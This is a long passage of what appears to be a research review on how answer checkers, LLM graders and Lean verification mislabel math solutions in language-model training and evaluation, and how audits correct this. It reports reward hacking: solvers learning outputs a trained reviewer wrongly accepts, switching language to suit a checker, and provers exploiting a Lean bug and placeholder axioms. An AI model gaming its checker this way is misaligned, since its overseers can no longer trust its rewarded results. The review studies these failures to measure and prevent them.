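Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check and graded with a language model. The gains there were 10.0 and 6.4 points, compared with average gains of 0.2 and 1.6 points across the other three benchmarks. They graded those three with PRIME, the checker used to train the baseline, so the TinyV-trained model got no credit for correct answers in a form that PRIME rejects.

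Huang and colleagues compared checkers in the same role, training Qwen2.5-7B and averaging over six benchmarks:

- With the rule-based checker alone, the model reached 55.0%.
- When an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reviewed the rejected answers, it reached 57.3%, for 25.7% more training time.
- When the reviewer was the same small model after extra training as a verifier, it reached only 55.6%.

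The trained reviewer had higher precision and recall on a fixed set of answers. But from about step 450, the solver's reward rose while GPT-4o's independent verdicts on its work became less favorable, because the solver had learned to write responses that this reviewer wrongly accepted. The published 55.6% comes from the best point in the run, so it does not reflect the later decline. The average verdict of a different verifier, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

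Cai and colleagues separated repairing the labels from correcting the update. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules only | Judge only | Rules, with appeals to a judge | Appeals and corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
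| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

For every model, training on a judge's verdicts gave worse results than training on the rules, and it left Llama below its starting point. Sending some of the rejected answers to the judge helped only one of the four models. The earlier audit of this judge on 500 MATH answers suggests a reason. Sending it every rejected answer in that audit would have wrongly credited at least three answers for each one rightly credited. Xu and colleagues gave TinyV the answer key as well as the response, which may explain their better results.

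Cai and colleagues' correction uses the appeals only to estimate the false negative rate. If the estimate is 20%, an accepted solution gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected one −0.8. A correct solution, which the checker accepts 80% of the time, has an average weight of zero, while a wrong one has a negative average weight, so on average the update only makes wrong solutions less likely. The correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules alone.

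The researchers use these weights instead of the normalised rewards because group normalisation would undo any correction that only shifts and rescales the reward. The corrected runs therefore also compare solutions within a group differently, and some of the gain may come from that change.

### A perfect checker still rewards lucky solutions

Relative to soundness, lucky solutions are systematic false positives that no repair to the checker removes.

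Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that, among the solutions the checker marks correct, the way of solving a problem that is most common at the start eventually replaces the others. If 30% of a model's attempts at a problem are sound and 5% reach the right answer by luck, the sound method should take over. If 1% of attempts at a hard problem are sound and 4% take the same shortcut, the shortcut should take over, and the matched-answer score would still rise to 100%. The theory treats each problem separately, but what a real model learns on one problem affects how it solves others, so the prediction is only a guide to the direction in which training pushes the model.

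In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on matched answers. Four annotators read its solutions to problems from four benchmarks and sorted those with right answers but flawed reasoning into six types.

| Type of flaw | What the model does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides or transforms without checking that it may | 34 |
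| Numerical coincidence | Uses an invalid method that happens to give the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a few cases and asserts the general rule | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right result with no derivation leading to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a convenient case that turns out to be the right one | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Makes an error that doesn't affect the requested answer | 15 |

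One problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model tried two pairs, found that both failed, and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It checked this pair only for *n* = 1 and stated that it was the only solution.

To find out where such jumps come from, Mang and colleagues made the model give only a final answer and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had shown a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw. On AIME, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer only 6.4% of the time, so the model had information about the answer before it reasoned.

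Mang and colleagues consider memorisation during earlier training a significant reason the model can jump to a correct answer. The problems are unlikely to be simply too easy, because the model solved fewer than 20% of these competition problems in one attempt even with reasoning. Blind guessing is also unlikely, because the answers vary so much. But a model can also estimate an answer from features of the problem. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the model's list of answers included 807, 808 and 810. The researchers acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation. Whatever the source of the jump, training on matched answers rewards it as much as a proof.

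Stronger models from 2025 had the same fault less often. Mang and colleagues selected 32 problems on which their small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers rested on flawed reasoning, as did 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's o4-mini. Because the problems were chosen to be hard, these shares are much higher than one would expect on a random sample.

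### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues then replaced the matched answer with a rubric as the training reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria for each problem, such as checking the conditions for a transformation or proving a general claim instead of testing examples. A small reward model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these criteria. The solver trained on these scores for 200 steps, the same number as the baseline trained on matched answers.

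The results below are for AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per problem. Gemini also judged whether solutions were sound. The first column is the soundness figure plus the published gap between the two measures.

| Training reward | At least one matched answer | At least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| Matched answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Rubric score | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The rubric-trained model beat the baseline by 36 points on soundness and by 26 points even on matched answers, which the baseline was trained to produce. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the soundness scores correspond to about 8 problems for the baseline and 19 for the rubric-trained model. The short training may also favour the rubric, since a score out of 10 gives the solver something to learn from even when all its final answers are wrong.

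Gemini was used at every stage, from writing the rubrics to judging the final solutions, so the solver could have learned to write solutions that Gemini approves rather than to reason well. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90) and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. But with 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly approves even one flawed solution, so both soundness figures are probably too high.

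Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 after rubric training, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer derivations, which have more room for small slips. Of the solutions that the reward model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed.

An alternative is to keep the matched answer as the reward but drop from training any solution on which it disagrees with a judge of the steps. Suppose a model's 100 solutions include 30 sound ones, 5 lucky ones that reach the right answer through flawed steps, and 65 with wrong answers. If the judge approves 90% of the sound solutions and 40% of the lucky ones, the filter keeps 27 sound and 2 lucky solutions as good examples, which cuts the flawed share from 14% to 7%. The filter also discards a solution when the checker rejects its right answer but the judge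 approves its steps, so the model isn't trained to avoid it. But on a problem with 4 lucky solutions for every sound one, lucky solutions would still outnumber sound ones after filtering, by 1.6 to 0.9. The filter can reduce the pressure towards a common shortcut, but it reverses that pressure only if the judge catches the shortcut often enough.

### Outcome-trained baselines in oversight experiments

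Comparisons of outcome and process supervision usually include a baseline model trained with answer matching. If the checker often rejects right answers, the baseline learns from worse labels, while a process reward that doesn't depend on the checker isn't affected. In the three sets of training runs above, the best treatment of false negatives raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.8 points, so a process-supervised model's lead of 2 or 3 points may come from the checker's errors. Retraining the baseline with a better checker can test this.

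Grading with the same checker has the opposite effect. The baseline has had thousands of chances in training to learn which forms of answer earn credit, and it keeps that advantage in the test. Xu and colleagues' results on the three benchmarks graded by PRIME may therefore understate TinyV's benefit. The baseline's handicap in training and its advantage in testing may not cancel out, and we can't tell from the final score alone which was larger.

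Experimenters also can't tell from the final-answer score whether training has damaged the model's reasoning, because a rise in lucky solutions can hide a fall in sound ones. To detect the damage, they would need to measure soundness separately, on solutions from before and after training.

The same analysis applies when a weak supervisor's verdicts replace the checker's. A strong model can learn despite the supervisor's random mistakes, but it may learn the systematic ones. The supervisor can also become less reliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. If such a verifier approved 90% of right solutions throughout training, its *J* would fall from 0.58 to 0.07 as the model improved, leaving almost no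 training signal.

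## What can correct or replace the answer key?

The easiest repairs keep final-answer matching and remove some of its errors. They can make the label closely match answer correctness, but they do little to show whether the reasoning is sound, because none of them examines the steps. Measuring soundness takes a person, a language model or a proof checker, and each makes its own errors.

### Better matching

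The simplest repair is the hybrid checker described earlier, in which a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' small verifier added only 6% to the time of each training step. Scoring finished solutions takes even less computation, since the model checks each rejected answer once.

Having a model recheck the answers that the rules reject helps only if the model rejects nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right, and the rules credit 602 of them and 6 of the 300 wrong ones. The Youden index is then 0.84. The model rechecks the other 98 right answers and 294 wrong ones. If it accepts 80% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones, the index rises to 0.93. If it instead accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the index falls to 0.66, worse than with the rules alone. Reading 80 of the answers the model accepted would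 distinguish these cases, because about 6 would be wrong in the first case and more than 40 in the second.

More accurate answer matching improves scoring more than it improves training. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model that classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify. Training with it improved the solver by only 0.8 points. Solvers also adapt to a checker's errors. One learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English.

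To correct wrong keys, an experimenter can have several strong models solve each problem and a person settle the cases where the models' most common answer differs from the key. The person is needed because majority answers can be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a model's majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. The method also misses a wrong key when the models' most common answer is the same wrong answer. The checker should flag problems without regard to which method failed them, and rescore every method afterwards, because inspecting only the apparent failures of a favoured method will find only the wrong keys that hurt it.

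An experimenter can also reduce lucky answers by choosing problems whose answers are hard to guess, and by asking three versions of each problem with different numbers, so that a solver has to be lucky three times. If each lucky answer has a 5% chance and the three are independent, that happens about once in 8,000 attempts. Variants would probably catch Minerva's accidentally correct count of the cubes between 25 and 250. They would not catch an invalid method that always gives the right answer, such as Minerva's false rule for sines. Each variant also needs its own reliable answer key.

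### Subtracting the checker's errors

An experimenter who knows the checker's error rates can work back from the score to the true share. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the authors of the 1978 paper on screening tests. If *m* is the score, *s* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of solutions that meet the target is

*q* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

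In the earlier example of equal errors, the better method scored 64.5%, with *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%. The formula gives (64.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 59.5/85 = 70%, which is the true value. For the baseline, which scored 56%, it gives (56 − 5)/85 = 60%.

The calculation takes almost no work, but its result is only as accurate as the two rates. If *f* were actually 10%, the better method's true share would be 68%. Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies chance variation, so a 4-point margin of error on the score becomes 4.7 points on the estimate. On a very hard benchmark, the formula can give a negative share. For example, a score of 3% with *f* = 5% gives −2.4%.

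Estimating *s* and *f* requires a sample of solutions whose soundness is known and which resemble those in the experiment. Rates from a weak solver on school problems are a poor guide to the rates for a strong solver on olympiad problems. Reading a sample of the experiment's own solutions is usually simpler.

### Designing a hand audit

Suppose a method gets 70% of its solutions credited. The experimenter draws 200 of the credited solutions at random, and readers find a flaw in 24 of them, or 12%. If the checker rejected no sound solution, the share of sound solutions is

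0.70 × (1 − 0.12) = 61.6%

With 200 readings, the 12% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Multiplying by 0.70 reduces that to about 3 points, so the sound share is roughly 58% to 65%. This range accounts only for the uncertainty from choosing which solutions to read. If the benchmark is a small sample of problems, the uncertainty is larger.

The assumption about rejected solutions is easy to test. If the experimenter also reads 100 of them and finds 5 sound ones, the estimate rises by 5% of the 30% that were rejected, or 1.5 points, to 63.1%. If they find none, sound solutions among the rejected ones could still account for up to about 1 point.

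Each method in the experiment needs its own audit, because the share of credited solutions that are flawed depends on the solver and on how a reward model selects its solutions. Suppose a second method scores 73%, but readers find flaws in 36 of 200 credited solutions, or 18%. Its sound share is then 59.9%, slightly below the first method's 61.6%. An experimenter who had audited only the first method and applied its 12% flaw rate to the second would have estimated 64.2% and wrongly concluded that the second method was better.

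Even with both audits, the difference is −1.7 points with a margin of 5 points either way, so it is unclear which method is better. Narrowing the margin to 2 points takes roughly 1,000 readings per method. At ten minutes a solution, two people reading 200 solutions each need about 67 hours in total.

When the experiment compares two reward models that select from the same samples, the readers can skip every problem on which both selected the same solution, since those problems cannot affect the difference between the models' scores. If the two agree on 300 of 500 problems, at most 400 solutions remain. Reading all of the remaining solutions that the checker marked correct leaves no sampling error in the difference on that benchmark, provided the checker did not reject any sound solution that either model selected.

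People grading solutions should not know which method wrote each one, and they need a written rule for minor mistakes before they start. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the size of process supervision's lead depended heavily on how strictly they counted mistakes, so a larger sample would not have settled how large the lead was.

### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 for experiments with few human labels and many automatic predictions. An automatic grader marks a large set of solutions, and people mark a small random sample that the grader has also marked. The estimate is the grader's average mark on the large set plus the average difference on the small sample, calculated as human marks minus grader marks.

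Suppose a language model grades 2,000 solutions and approves 67%. People read another 200 solutions from the same method and approve 124 (62%), while the model approves 132 of those 200 (66%). The model's approval rate is 4 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 67% − 4 points = 63%.

Combining the model's verdicts with the human readings narrows the margin of error. The 200 human readings alone would give a margin of 6.7 points either way. If the model and the readers disagreed on 16 of those solutions, 12 that only the model approved and 4 that only the readers approved, the combined estimate would have a margin of 4.4 points. Matching that margin without the model would take about 470 human readings.

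The estimate is unbiased even if the grader is inaccurate, because the human-labeled sample measures the grader's average error. A poor grader only makes the estimate less precise. If it disagreed with the readers on 40% of solutions, the margin of error would be wider than with human labels alone, although later versions of the estimation method guard against this by giving a weak grader less weight. The human-labeled sample must be random and drawn from the arm being estimated, so two arms need two samples. Any mistakes the human readers make remain in the estimate.

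### How well models grade proofs

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of automated graders with human verdicts. It uses 1,000 olympiad proofs that humans had already scored from 0 to 7, and counts a 6 or 7 as a pass. Three inexpensive open models graded the proofs, and they also saw a reference proof. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published precision, recall and share of passes.

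| Grader | Agreement with humans | Accepts, of proofs humans passed | Accepts, of proofs humans failed | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models must pass the proof | 87.9% | 78% | 7% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 81% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 91% | 16% | 0.75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 84.2% | 89% | 18% | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 80.1% | 95% | 28% | 0.68 |
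| Fails every proof | 65.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The 87.9% agreement appears to be the highest measured on a large set in 2025 or 2026. An automated judge matched olympiad medallists more often, in 48 of 50 cases, but that sample left out half-finished arguments. The agreement rate also makes the graders look better than they are, because a grader that failed every proof would agree 66% of the time. With an index of 0.71 to 0.75, a true gain of 10 points in sound proofs would be measured as only 7 or 8, even if the grader had the same error rates for both methods. Human graders had failed nearly one in seven of the proofs that all three models passed.

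At May 2026 prices, grading a proof cost less than a cent with all three cheap models together and about 16 cents with Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, Opus and the majority vote of the three cheap models agreed with humans equally often (85.5%). The reference proof probably accounts for much of the cheap models' accuracy. Grayzel cites a study in which cheap graders without one trailed the leading models by about 10% in accuracy.

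Graders do worse when the flaws are subtle and the score has more levels. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, produced 48 solutions by inserting errors worth a chosen number of points into correct solutions to the 2025 United States olympiad. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. Two human experts reached 0.76. Every model in the main comparison stayed below 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

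Several models also graded too generously. Based on each model's most frequent grade from 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro Preview marked the solutions on average about 1.4 points too high out of 7, and Kimi K2.5 more than 2 points too high. In Ospanov and colleagues' own method, the model first writes a justification for each possible grade. It then repeatedly rates how fair one of these justifications is, while an algorithm chooses which grade's justification to rate next, favouring grades that have scored well or seldom been tried. This method raised Gemini's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63 but improved the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only from 0.64 to 0.66.

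These results may be more relevant than Grayzel's to an answer-key experiment, because a flawed solution with the right answer also looks mostly sound. But they are imprecise, because they come from only 48 solutions to six problems.

A grader's error can depend on which model's work it grades. On 35 olympiad problems in *MathNet* (2026), human experts gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 46.8%, while four model graders gave it scores from 31% to 72%, with an average of 46.0%. For GPT-5, in one of the test's settings, the same four graders averaged 87.1%, compared with the experts' 76.8%. A correction fitted to one model's scores would therefore have been wrong for the other's.

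Using more graders does not always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly improved a grader at all. They had better results by rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error, first checking the whole proof and then its halves and quarters, which takes at most seven checks. With GPT-5-mini on the same 1,000 proofs, the share of flawed proofs caught rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 85%. (They counted only a full 7 as correct.)

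If the grader's verdicts are also the training signal, an audit done before training doesn't cover what happens afterwards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were reworded. The model had partly learned to write in a style that the reward model scored highly.

### Human labels also contain errors

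All these comparisons treat the human grade as the truth. Huang, Tang and colleagues checked this by rereading proofs that their method had rejected but human graders had given full marks.

| Grader | Proofs reread | Critical error found | Minor error | Objection groundless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
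| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the supposed false alarms pointed to critical errors that the human graders had missed. If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical of the 15% of full-mark proofs that it rejected, about 7% of all full-mark proofs contain a critical error. The researchers classified the cases themselves and had an interest in the result, so an independent rereading would be useful. Still, part of the disagreement that Grayzel measured on the same benchmark may come from the human graders' mistakes.

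Human graders don't agree perfectly either. Ospanov and colleagues' two experts gave identical scores to 58% of solutions and scores within one point of each other to 85%. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory questions, Cohen's kappa was 0.52 to 0.57 between two experts and 0.48 to 0.64 between a model grader and the experts. When a model agrees with each expert about as well as the experts agree with each other, closer agreement with one expert isn't evidence that it grades better.

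The figure of about 20% wrong labels in PRM800K is harder to assess. Gupta and Joshi take it from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper about training a mathematical language model, and give no sample size or marking rule. It is a reasonable warning that step labels are noisy, but too loosely documented to use in a correction formula.

### What a formal proof certifies

Lean checks the steps of a proof without relying on a reader's judgment. Its kernel, a small program at the core of the system, accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the rules. This guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original problem. A mistranslated statement has the same effect as a wrong answer key. Every solver fails if the translation makes the problem impossible, and solvers get credit for something the benchmark didn't ask if it makes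 the problem easier.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five sets of Lean problems and found several ways in which a translation can go wrong:

- In Lean's arithmetic, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 is 0, so a formula copied from paper can change its meaning without any warning.
- A set of conditions can contradict itself. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the theorem becomes trivial to prove. This happened in a version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems.
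- The source can be wrong. One problem claims that the integer solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. For *n* = 1 this gives *x* = 2 and *y* = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The roles of *x* and *u* are swapped.

Judging a translation into Lean is difficult even for specialists. Ammanamanchi and colleagues present a linear algebra exercise as faulty because its Lean version omits a condition they call essential, that a space has finite dimension. But the exercise only needs a subspace that complements the kernel of a map, and the axiom of choice, which Lean provides, guarantees one in any dimension. So the Lean version is true, and more general than the textbook's.

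Their automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems. Of these warnings, 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because many versions are copies of one another and most warnings concern possible hazards. Half of the 398 come from a single benchmark, which asserted its problems as axioms. In FormalMath, the largest collection, the checks certified 141 faults in 5,560 statements, affecting at most 2.5% of them. The checks can't detect a valid translation that changes the problem's meaning. Language models are not yet a good substitute for human readers in checking translations. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known translation errors in a test set, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

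Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that could not be solved as written. Two provers had solved none of them before the correction. Afterward, one solved 3 and the other solved 2. Repairing the weakened statements in another benchmark, ProofNet, lowered the provers' scores. The effects of unsolvable problems and weakened statements can therefore partly cancel, leaving a plausible total score.

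Loopholes in the checking software can also let invalid proofs pass. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let one proof-search command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it. Lean's usual placeholder for a missing proof also adds the unproved statement to the system as if it were an axiom, so a prover can cite that statement as the proof of the same problem.

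### Using Lean to check an answer

Formal proof can also label ordinary answers when no key exists. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the most common answer among eight solutions to a problem, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and has a prover try to prove it. If the proof succeeds, every solution with that answer earns the reward. Checking one answer per problem instead of eight reduces the computation needed.

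On Chen and colleagues' training set, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean procedure verified were right, and it verified 88.0% of the right answers. For a language model used as a judge, the figures were 75.9% and 96.1%. If half of the answers checked were right, the Lean procedure would have passed 16% of the wrong ones and the judge 31%. Chen and colleagues attribute the procedure's errors to the steps before the proof, such as the translation, and not to Lean's logic. Models trained with the procedure scored about as well as models trained with the answer key. In three comparisons, the averages over nine benchmarks were 35.4% with the procedure and 35.6% with the answer key, 31.9% and 31.5%, and 43.9% for both.

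When a good key exists, though, matching answers is more precise than the Lean procedure, at over 99% in Huang, Zeng and colleagues' audit. The Lean procedure also doesn't measure whether the solver's reasoning is sound, because the kernel checks the prover's own proof and not the solver's derivation. The flawed solution to the Tyrion face-mask problem would still earn the reward, since its answer, 12, is provably right. To certify the reasoning, the solver has to write its argument in Lean, or someone has to translate that argument faithfully, step by step.

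### Checking proofs in small pieces

Translating whole proofs into Lean is often impractical because the libraries don't cover much of current mathematics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming the results that module relies on are correct, and a final step determines which objections matter. The procedure runs several times, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the proof.

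In a proof for one olympiad problem, an early lemma established that a set cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later module used the lemma as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, but {1, −2} satisfies the lemma and has members of both signs. A reader of the whole proof could easily miss this mistake, but a checker that sees the lemma's exact wording next to the step that uses it has a better chance of catching it.

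Barkallah and colleagues compared this modular approach with asking the same model to find errors in the original proof. On 200 competition proofs, both approaches found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular one raised fewer false objections. On 100 research papers whose authors had later admitted a total of 109 errors, the modular approach found more of those errors. The third benchmark was a small set of research-level proofs by AI systems. On all three, the modular approach caught more errors at every level of precision.

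The number of model calls grows with the length of the proof. A proof with 20 modules needs at least 22 calls, or 176 if the procedure runs eight times. The final verdict comes from a language model rather than a proof-checking kernel, so it is still an estimate and can be a false positive or a false negative. Rewriting the proof can also repair or introduce a flaw, so an optional step compares the new version with the original to catch such changes.

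### What a paper should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training experiments, and much of it applies to any experiment scored by matched answers. Together with the audits above, it suggests that a paper should give:

- the target, answer correctness or soundness, and the denominator of any error rate;
- the checker's name, version and settings, how it finds the final answer, and whether the same checker supplied the training signal;
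- how many keys the researchers checked and changed, and whether they rescored every method afterwards;
- the false positive and false negative rates on each method's own solutions, and for training runs the rates at the start and at the end;
- for a hand audit, the number of solutions read from each method, the number found flawed, the rule for minor mistakes and how often the readers agreed;
- for a model grader, what it saw (key, reference solution, marking scheme) and its agreement with people on the solutions in the experiment;
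- for formal problems, the versions of Lean and its library, the axioms allowed, and who compared the formal statements with the originals.

Releasing the solutions with their verdicts may be more useful than any single item on the list, because other researchers can then repeat the audit without rerunning the experiment. They could apply a stricter or more lenient rule, since annotators disagree about what counts as a flaw, or use a better grader, since graders improve quickly.
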